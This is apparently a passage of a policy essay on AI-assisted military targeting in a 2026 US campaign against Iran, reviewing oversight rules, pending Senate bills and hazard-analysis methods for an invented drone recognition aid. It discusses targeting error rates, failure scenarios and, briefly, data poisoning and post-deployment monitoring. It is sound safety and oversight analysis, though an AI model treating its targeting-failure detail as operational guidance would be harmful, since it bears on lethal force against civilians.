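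The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying that the attack on Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. It is much less clear how many of those targets Claude proposed, because hundreds were preplanned. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools can reduce hours or days of work to seconds, but DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems.

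The critique's total of 13,000 "strikes" should be 13,000 targets, going by Caine's words in the Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the same total for 38 days, and credited Maven with helping to conduct the missions, in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Two official counts show how the pace changed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. Subtraction yields these rough averages:

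| Days of the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

War on the Rocks also cites a claim by Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the software, that it has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Based on the official counts, the campaign almost certainly never struck that many in a day, so the figure may refer to how many targets the software can propose.

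Comparisons with earlier wars need similar care. War on the Rocks puts the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. The 2003 invasion came before Maven, so they cannot both be right about targets struck per day.

The critique's most recent accuracy figures are from 2024, when Maven correctly identified 60% of objects in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and human analysts identified 84%. CSIS reports that in the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in Iraq. The software could therefore save a lot of labour even though it was worse than people at recognising objects. Analysts review its labels, so a 60% identification rate does not mean that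 40% of strikes would go wrong. The software has changed since those evaluations, but War on the Rocks argues that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed.

The War on the Rocks critique also reports that the Pace-Setting Projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations and that the department has said nothing about their status. Hegseth required monthly reports to his deputy but did not require their publication, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the demonstrations were missed or just not announced. The critique wrongly credits NSPM-11 with a one-month deadline for deploying new models. The published text contains no such deadline, and the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's memorandum.

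Sources also disagree about whether the tempo achieved its purpose. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Cooper said that the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days. But in November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described Iran as still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

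### What a later fix can and cannot repair

Fielding a system early and correcting it in use works when users notice faults soon, developers can fix them, and the faults do little lasting harm in the meantime. Muddled summaries from a planning assistant and a map that loads too slowly both meet these conditions.

A targeting error may meet none of them. The number of mistakes made before a correction is roughly the number of targets per day, times the error rate, times the days needed to find and fix the fault. If 1% of targets were wrong, a force striking the campaign's average of 340 targets a day would hit 34 wrong ones in ten days. At the first day's pace, it would hit 10 in 24 hours, too soon for feedback "within days" to prevent any of them.

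The Minab school was among the first day's targets. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths there and, based on the available reporting, attributes the strike to out-of-date intelligence. Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, describes any role for AI as unclear, so the strike is not evidence that a learned component failed. It does show the limit of correcting in use, because updating an old record may take only minutes but doesn't help the people already killed.

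Some disclosures are equally permanent. Conley's warning tool moved Top Secret material to a lower classification in seconds. If it ever passed on a detail that identified a source, repairing the tool would not make the information secret again.

Defenders of speed reply that people made deadly targeting errors long before AI. Stanley acknowledges that machines make mistakes too, and wants people and software to check each other. That could reduce errors if the people have time to check and someone monitors the results. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials from three of the ten military AI projects surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small and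 some projects were at an early stage, but correcting systems in use depends on that monitoring.

A more promising reply is to make the tests faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes a call to industry, with a March 2026 deadline, for tools that would run newly released models through tests built around particular missions and show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. With such tools, a program might test a model thoroughly and still deploy it within 30 days. But Hegseth set the 30-day target in January, before the department had asked industry for the tools.

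## The case for making analysis and verification compulsory

No statute requires hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can probably waive it. People who want such checks to remain in place even when a defense secretary is in a hurry have therefore turned to Congress. In June 2026, senators proposed three bills that would make senior officials review military AI before troops use it.

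How firmly a rule binds the Department of Defense depends on who can repeal or waive it. Only Congress can repeal a statute, and a bill has no force until it becomes law. The department can rewrite or waive its own directives, although its staff must follow them until it does. A memorandum of principles is weaker because a program can usually go ahead without showing that it followed the principles. MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor once a contract cites it.

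### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate.

A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself must normally pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the plans. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within a set time and area, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment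 replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the reviewers check that the safeguards and training are in place and the tests have been done. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

Unlike the senior reviews, the testing duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, even if software found and ranked those targets. All these weapons need verification and validation of their hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. If developers later change the software, they must test again to show that the critical safety features still work.

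Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. So are supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attack, provided these systems target objects such as missiles, not people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems that are not weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

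Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the process. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw these additions more as help for developers than as a new restriction.

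The directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. Current policy therefore requires a hazard analysis for an autonomous weapon, but only because one departmental document cites another, and the department can change both.

### The revision that has not appeared

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by late October. The 2023 text therefore remains the one to go by, and outsiders cannot yet say whether the revision will keep the directive's two reviews.

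In April 2026, the military approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not provide. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be true today, since the passage about AI initiating actions describes future systems. But Congress could not have made a similar change to a statute without a public vote.

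### What happened to voluntary guidance

Supporters of compulsory rules can now cite *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) study published on 14 October 2026, which examines how the Pentagon has carried out its "Responsible AI" policy. A 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary set out the policy's six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. A 2022 plan then divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

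GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives both sides of the main answers:

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks of using it in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

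Officials for four of the ten also told GAO that the project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

The teams behind the six projects with known risks had at least begun a hazard analysis. The four teams that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or among those still at an early stage. The four projects without matching requirements are also a concern, because testers verify a system against its requirements. If no requirement covers monitoring, for example, a program can pass every test without any means of monitoring.

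This is modest evidence. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are among the 378 AI uses the department reported by February 2026. Officials were describing their own projects, and GAO had no comparison group of projects under binding rules. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it cannot show how the strategy affected safety. The guidance also had some effect without being law, since nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

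Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. The council meant to help the services solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that period.

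Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo", not a department instruction. GAO asked the department to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. It did not propose turning the tenets into law. GAO's recommendations involve a narrower kind of compulsion than the June bills propose, but they fit the evidence better in one respect, because a law requiring reviews does not by itself provide the staff to do them.

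### What Congress has already required

Congress has so far legislated on only some of the hazards that a full analysis would cover. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, requires the department to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to apply them to contractors. The standards must address threats such as data poisoning, the deliberate tampering with training data. This covers hazards created by an enemy or a careless supplier, but not a detector that mistakes tractors for trucks when nobody has tampered with it.

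Section 1533 comes closer. It sets up a team from across the department to assess AI models, and it requires the assessment framework due in June 2027. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethical use. The team will decide whether it also includes hazard analysis.

Section 1061 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The department keeps its power to grant waivers but will find it harder to do so quietly, which meets part of what Human Rights Watch had asked for. The public may still not learn of the waivers, because the notices can be classified.

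### The Coons-Reed bill

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute and extend it to other military AI. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would review each system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. The bill uses "verification" to mean this official's confirmation that a list of conditions has been met, rather than an engineer's check of the system itself.

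At the early review, the Under Secretary would confirm that the design minimises the probability and consequences of failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that plans exist for realistic tests. The tests would have to be more demanding where an unintended attack would do more harm. Before fielding, the Under Secretary would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and confirm that the safety features and training are in place.

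Someone would also have to watch for changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system. For the truck detector, such changes could include the start of the harvest, a new camera that sends blurrier pictures, or crews beginning to use the detector at night. Any of these could make the detector dangerous even if nobody changed its software.

The bill also sorts systems into two levels, which it calls levels of human judgment although they measure risk. An autonomous weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Other "artificial intelligence capabilities" belong in Level 2 if they use legally protected personal or health data, or if their failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the mission. Neither criterion includes danger to civilians. A tool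 that finds nearly every enemy launcher but occasionally nominates a school as a target might still perform its mission, and so stay in Level 1.

The levels would change little in practice. Both require the same two reviews, and Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment for AI that is not a weapon.

An approval would last three years, which is a long time for software that may change every month. It would also cover "substantially similar" variants, a phrase the bill does not define. A retrained detector with the same camera and purpose might count as similar even if it had started to mislabel ambulances. The retrained version would still get some checking, because a separate clause requires new tests after changes, to ensure that critical safety features still work.

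Ten categories of weapon or system would be exempt. Most come from the directive, but the exemption for weapons that intercept incoming attacks is wider because it drops the condition that they defend a particular base or vehicle. One new category would let the department field a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the Secretary, after a full review, found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the defence committees of Congress, and any one of them could deny the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

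### Schiff's HALO Act and the Gillibrand bill

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, stays closer to the directive's process and is stricter about changes. It keeps the directive's two groups of senior reviewers. An approval would not cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differed materially from those of the approved version. The variant would need a new risk assessment and both reviews.

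| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Department policy | Bill | Bill |
| Early review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development | Before formal development |
| Reviewers | Three senior officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding | Three senior officials at each stage |
| When approval ends | After a substantial change | After three years | After a material change |
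| In an emergency | The deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews but not the legal review | The under secretary may waive the updated legal review | No general waiver |

HALO would also remove the exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons whose engagement zones include densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would have to certify that these weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects among clutter. The most useful provision for hazard analysts may be a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, where a team assessing a new detector could look up what went wrong with older ones.

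Within about a year of the act's passage, systems already in use would need a written attestation that they comply with the rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. The department would have to stop using any system that did not comply. But the drafting is muddled, because the same clause provides for the Secretary to give any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". A defense secretary who wanted to keep a non-compliant targeting tool would surely rely on those words.

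The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, bases its requirements on how the AI is used instead of the type of weapon. It designates certain uses as "high-consequence", including intelligence fusion and target recommendation for lethal operations. Before such a use, an official of under secretary rank or higher would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system and documented its intended missions, known limitations, assumptions and "failure modes". The department would also need a way to monitor the system after deployment and fallback procedures for when it fails.

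Bills like these seldom pass on their own. Sponsors usually try to attach them to the annual defence act, and the fiscal 2027 act is the obvious choice. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### "System safety" without a hazard analysis

Neither Coons-Reed nor HALO mentions hazard analysis. Both list "system safety" beside cybersecurity and protection against tampering, as if it were a feature that engineers install. In MIL-STD-882E, system safety is a process, and finding the hazards is an early step.

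HALO comes closer to requiring that process. Its design rules call for system safety in accordance with military standards, which today would mean MIL-STD-882E, and its early review requires a "risk assessment". But the bill puts the risk assessment in the same clause as the legal review and has the department's lawyers coordinate both, so a program office might reasonably produce a legal memorandum. Coons-Reed cites an instruction for cybersecurity but names no standard for system safety. It would require a working group to issue safety standards for AI, which could fill the gap.

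Neither bill would make an official's approval depend on a written list of hazards. A defender of the bills could answer that nobody can confirm that a design "minimizes the probability and consequences of failures" without first listing the failures, and a careful official would ask for that list. But a busy official could see that the truck detector has a test report and a lock on protected areas, and approve it without learning how it handles tractors at dusk.

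Congress could easily close this gap by requiring a hazard log, which records each known hazard, its estimated risk, the remedy, the evidence that the remedy works, and who accepted the remaining risk. Programs that follow MIL-STD-882E already keep one. The Gillibrand bill comes closest to this by requiring programs to document failure modes, but a program could comply by writing "mislabels tractors at dusk" without working out what a mortar crew might do with the label or how to prevent it.

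### Legal weapons review

A treaty already requires many countries to carry out one kind of check before fielding a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges the protocol's member states to decide, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and the United States, which has not, carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

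A legal review and a hazard analysis cover different questions. Lawyers check, for example, whether commanders can direct a weapon at a military target and limit its effects. The truck detector is probably lawful if crews can use it with proper precautions, but it may still lead them to kill farmers by mistake. The lawyers also depend on the engineers, because they cannot judge whether a learned component tells trucks from tractors without knowing how often and where it fails. If they review the weapon before the hazard analysis, they have to guess at both.

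Article 36 also lets each state choose its own review method and does not require it to publish the result. It covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare", and states may disagree about whether software that only ranks targets is any of these.

On emergency waivers, Coons-Reed is weaker than the Department of Defense policy it would replace. The current policy allows urgent need to override every requirement except the legal review. The bill would let the Under Secretary waive the updated legal review required before fielding if a system is going to a real conflict or serves a "compelling national interest". It calls the waiver temporary, but allows it to run "for longer than one year" and sets no maximum. The preliminary legal review would still take place, but before prototyping, when there are no test results from the finished system.

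### Britain and the international commitments

Britain has made its checks compulsory through internal policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the ministry, not just in weapons, so it covers a target-ranking tool. Teams must assess and manage the risks of their AI throughout its life, and each major branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer to answer for responsible AI. These requirements add to the older British requirement for a safety case. The ministry can rewrite JSP 936 without a vote in Parliament, so the policy's legal force is closer to that of Directive 3000.09 than to that of a statute.

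The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life cycle, and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It matters here mainly as evidence that life-cycle testing is not an eccentric demand, since the American government asked other countries to accept it.

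Human Rights Watch and others want a treaty on autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and to report to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The group's mandate does not settle whether the instrument should be a treaty, so even if the group agreed on a text, states would still have to negotiate any binding rules. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they largely leave out software that advises a human.

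### Definitions that miss the system

The most serious objection to the existing rules and to two of the bills is that they would not cover the kind of software that did much of the targeting in Iran. CSIS argues that software that runs an AI-enabled kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. The present definition requires a senior review for a drone that picks its own target, but not for a program that nominates a thousand targets for hurried officers to approve.

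The truck detector sits on an unarmed surveillance station and a person decides whether to fire, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09. HALO covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets, but exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It is unclear whether Coons-Reed covers the detector. Its reviews would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill does not define, but it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program office could argue either way, and one with a deadline would presumably argue that the detector is exempt. Only the Gillibrand bill clearly covers the detector, because the crew uses it to support lethal targeting decisions.

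Just Security takes a milder view than CSIS and thinks the directive's definitions need tightening, not an overhaul. It warns that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

Definitions based on use also have a drawback. The Gillibrand bill also lists mission-critical logistics as a possible high-consequence use, and an under secretary who must personally approve software for ordering spare parts will have less time to review targeting tools. A definition that is too broad still seems better than one that is too narrow, because Congress can shorten the list, but nobody reviews a system the definition leaves out.

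### Rigid rules and too few reviewers

Critics of compulsory review can make a strong case that it would overload senior officials. If Coons-Reed covered all 378 reported AI uses, renewing each approval every three years would require 126 reviews a year, or about one every two working days, in addition to the Under Secretary's reviews of new uses. Officials think the true number of uses is higher. Under HALO, a program that made a material change every month would need 24 reviews a year, each by three of the Pentagon's busiest officials. They would either delay the updates or approve them on their staff's word without reviewing them properly.

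Supporters can reply that most of these systems don't need review by an under secretary. MIL-STD-882E already matches the rank of the official to the size of the risk, and Congress could do the same. It could use the two levels in Coons-Reed if danger to civilians helped determine the level for every kind of AI and if Level 1 systems went to a more junior reviewer. HALO's problem is harder to solve because some check has to follow each retraining, but a test team could do it by repeating the relevant trials. Senior officials could review the system again when those trials reveal a new hazard or the system gets a new use.

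Even faster reviews would need staff. Both bills give a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon has cut, and the Responsible AI Division has seven empty posts. Congress would have to fund testing staff as well as require tests, because a statutory duty without staff may only produce more paperwork.

### Rules that go out of date

A statute that described today's tests in detail might soon be useless, or even harmful. HALO partly runs this risk because it defines the department's ethical principles and its 2022 plan by their wording on 1 January 2025. The date looks like a precaution against a secretary who might weaken them, but it would also tie systems of the 2030s to a plan that the department wrote before it used language models for targeting. Coons-Reed mostly avoids this problem by referring to each instruction "or successor instruction",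 but the department could then replace an instruction with a laxer one.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the method to technical standards. A duty to list the hazards, show that the remedies work, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk would have made sense for a missile in 1969 and would make sense for an AI agent today. The statute can leave engineers to decide how many trials a detector needs or how to test a language model, since they can update their methods every year. The weak point at present is that the standard still lacks guidance on machine learning. If a law required hazard analysis now, it would take effect before engineers had agreed on a method, though it might also speed up the search for one because contractors would need it.

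### Waivers

Opponents of a strict law say that war will always require exceptions. The military sometimes needs a system within a week, as Conley's staff did when Iranian air defences threatened their aircraft, and officials would be tempted to evade a law that allowed no exceptions. Supporters worry that "urgent need" and "compelling national interest" can describe almost anything during a long campaign.

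The Gillibrand bill handles one kind of emergency well, by delaying notice to Congress rather than waiving it. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours after the deployment if it explained why.

A waiver for hazard analysis could work in a similar way. The department could postpone the long field trial but not the hazard log, which a small team can start in a day or two from what the developers already know. A mortar crew that received the detector early would then at least know from the log that nobody had tested it at dusk. The waiver would expire on a fixed date unless an official renewed it under his own name.

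## What a hazard analysis of a military AI system examines

The quality of a hazard log depends on how well engineers search for hazards. They have several established methods for this, most of them developed for hardware and hand-written software. These methods can usually identify which of a learned component's tasks could kill someone. They are much worse at identifying when the component will do those tasks badly, and worse still at estimating how often.

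The methods are easiest to compare on a single example, here an invented drone that carries a camera and one guided missile. A learned component, the recognition aid, finds vehicles in the video and labels them. When it labels one a rocket launcher, it proposes that vehicle as a target to an operator on the ground. A separate tracking program keeps a box around the vehicle as it moves. If the operator accepts the proposal and a commander then gives permission, the operator fires. For the first 20 seconds of the missile's flight, the operator can still steer it into empty ground.

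### Functional hazard analysis

Functional hazard analysis asks what happens if each of the system's functions fails. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) sets out the procedure for American military programs. Analysts break the system into parts and list everything each part does, including functions that its documents leave out. They then suppose that each function is missing, gives a wrong result, happens out of order or happens at the wrong time. For the labelling function, the results might be:

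| Failure | Possible consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher gets no label | The crew searches by eye and the launcher may escape | No direct mishap |
| An ambulance gets the label "launcher" | The crew kills the patients | Catastrophic |
| A proposal appears before the map of protected sites has loaded | The crew strikes a launcher without noticing the clinic beside it | Catastrophic |
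| A correct label appears after the launcher has driven off | The crew wastes a few minutes | Negligible |

A function's overall rating is the worst one it receives, so labelling counts as safety-critical. The analyst can reach this result without knowing whether the labels come from a neural network or a list of rules. That makes the method easy to apply to AI, but for the same reason the analysis doesn't show which ambulances the aid mislabels.

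### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's parts. Engineers ask how each part could fail, what the effect would be, and how anyone would notice. They often score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A fogged lens might get 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, with a 1 for detection because the operator would see the fog at once. A mislabelled ambulance might get 5 × 2 × 4 = 40. The scores help a team decide what to fix first, but a rare, deadly fault (5 × 1 × 3 = 15) can tie with a frequent, trivial one (1 × 5 × 3 = 15).

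A lens can fail in only a few ways, but a trained network has no damaged part for an engineer to find when it makes a mistake, because it runs the same calculation on an ambulance as on a launcher. Listing "mislabels a vehicle" as a possible failure adds little, since any recogniser can do that. *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, presents an open-source version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for machine learning. Its presenter, Paul Schmitt, concedes that opaque models challenge traditional safety analysis. The method is more useful if engineers treat the steps that produce the network, such as collecting and labelling pictures, as the parts to analyse.

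A fault tree starts with one mishap and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A strike on a civilian vehicle requires the aid to propose the vehicle, the operator to accept it and the commander to approve it, so an AND gate joins the three events. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough. For example, the aid could propose a civilian vehicle because of a bad label or because the box has slipped off a real launcher.

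Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is a civilian vehicle. In trials on unlabelled video, the operator and the commander each miss 1 such error in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 in 10,000 per proposal, which is Remote in the standard's matrix and makes the risk Serious. But in use, both look at the same blurred picture, already labelled "launcher". If each misses half of the errors, the chance is 1 in 400 and the risk is High. The fault tree is the same in both cases. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities want evidence of "sufficient AND-Gate protection", and for a system like this one, that evidence has to show that the operator's and the commander's mistakes are independent.

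### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which no component fails. People can die when components that work properly give each other the wrong commands, or the right ones at the wrong time. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could produce them.

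The losses are whatever the people involved want to avoid. In the Army's version, as Mutuel describes it, analysts draw up a list of stakeholders that includes noncombatants as well as commanders, aircrews and maintenance staff, and ask what each values. For the drone, the losses include the deaths of civilians or friendly troops, the destruction of a protected building, and the escape of a launcher that later fires on friendly troops. Four hazards could lead to them:

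- The system treats a civilian or friendly vehicle as an accepted target.
- The missile heads for something other than the accepted vehicle.
- The crew cannot call off a strike when circumstances change.
- A launcher in plain view gets no proposal.

The control structure is a loop. The commander permits or forbids a strike. The operator can accept, reject, fire or abort, and the weapon-control software carries out these commands by sending the position of the accepted box to the missile. Information flows back as the camera films the vehicle, the aid labels it, the tracker follows it and the screen shows the result. The operator acts on a mental picture of the scene, which may be wrong or out of date. The aid's labels largely determine which vehicles the operator considers, although the aid never commands the missile.

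An action can be unsafe in four ways, and each suggests something to look for:

| What makes the action unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone takes it | The operator accepts a proposal when the vehicle in the box is an ambulance |
| Nobody takes it | The operator does not abort when a school bus stops beside the launcher |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator accepts a correct proposal just after the box has moved to another vehicle |
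| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An acceptance stays in force after the launcher has left and a tractor has parked in its place |

The analysts ask why a careful operator might accept a proposal too late. In one scenario, a launcher and a bus pass each other on a road lined with trees, and the tracker loses the launcher behind a tree and picks up the bus instead. The aid labels each box only once to save computing time, so the box keeps the label "launcher" when it moves to the bus. The video reaches the operator 1.5 seconds late, so the screen still shows the launcher when the operator accepts the proposal. The acceptance applies to the numbered box, which is now around the bus.

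Every part met its specification. The aid labelled the launcher correctly, the tracker found a vehicle again within the allowed three seconds, and the video delay stayed under its two-second limit. Testing the aid on 10,000 pictures would not have revealed the hazard, because the gap is in the requirements, none of which covered what should happen to a label or an acceptance when the tracker loses its vehicle. A good team might find the same scenario by asking the timing question in a functional hazard analysis. STPA leads to it more directly because the analysts must ask what the operator knows when pressing the button.

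### From the unsafe action to a test

The bus carries passengers, so the severity is Catastrophic. Suppose operators in exercises accepted a proposal just after such a switch 4 times in 2,000. If the crew would have fired each time, the probability is 1 in 500, or Occasional, and the risk is High. But with only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 200, and at the lower end the risk would be only Serious.

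The team then works down the standard's list of remedies:

1. Design out the hazard by cutting the link between the aid's boxes and the missile. The operator would have to aim by hand, which would lose much of the aid's speed.
2. Change the design so that the system cancels the label and any acceptance when the tracker loses the vehicle.
3. Add a lock that blocks firing unless the vehicle now in the box matches the picture the operator saw when accepting it.
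4. Make the box flash after an interruption.
5. Teach crews that boxes can jump between vehicles.

If commanders will not give up the link, the team might choose the design change and the lock, with the flashing box as a backup. Training alone would be cheap but would leave the bus in danger whenever the operator was tired.

The requirement might read: "If the tracker loses a vehicle for more than 0.2 seconds, the system shall cancel the vehicle's label and any acceptance, and shall refuse any acceptance based on video recorded before the loss." Without the last clause, the system could cancel the old acceptance and then receive a new one from an operator who, because of the video delay, was still looking at the launcher.

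To test this, engineers could drive a launcher and a bus past each other behind trees 300 times, at different speeds and with the longest permitted delay, while operators press "accept" around the moment of the switch. The system passes if no acceptance transfers to the bus. Even 300 runs without a failure would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 100. The cancellation rule is ordinary code, so engineers can also read it line by line. The test does not cover vehicles that pass so close together that the tracker never registers a loss. Only the lock protects against that, and if it uses another neural network to compare pictures, engineers have a second learned component to analyse.

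### Software control categories and level of rigour

MIL-STD-882E does not require the same scrutiny of all software. Analysts first put each function into one of five software control categories, according to how much it controls and whether anything can intervene. They combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap to get a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical. The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the set of analyses and tests that the function must undergo. For a function that could contribute to a death, the scheme works like this:

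| Control category | The software's role | Criticality index | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene safely | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that needs immediate action | 1 | As above |
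| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs safety-related decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | None | 5 | None |

The U.S. Air Force's Arnold test centre still uses these categories in its May 2026 rules, changing only the numbers to letters.

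The recognition aid's category depends on whether its safeguards count as independent. A program office might put the aid in category 3 because an operator and a commander both check its proposals. An analyst could object that two people looking at the same labelled picture are not several independent safeguards, and put the aid in category 2. If the office then adds the lock and a second sensor on another aircraft, category 3 becomes much easier to defend. The aid needs code analysis in category 2 but not in category 3, even though the network and its mistakes are the same.

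### Why reading the code does little

For ordinary software, code analysis is strong evidence. Suppose the weapon-control program allows firing only if the operator has accepted the target, the target is outside every protected area, and nobody has aborted. A common technique, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here. All three conditions hold in the first test, and the missile fires. A different condition fails in each of the other three, and the missile stays on the drone.

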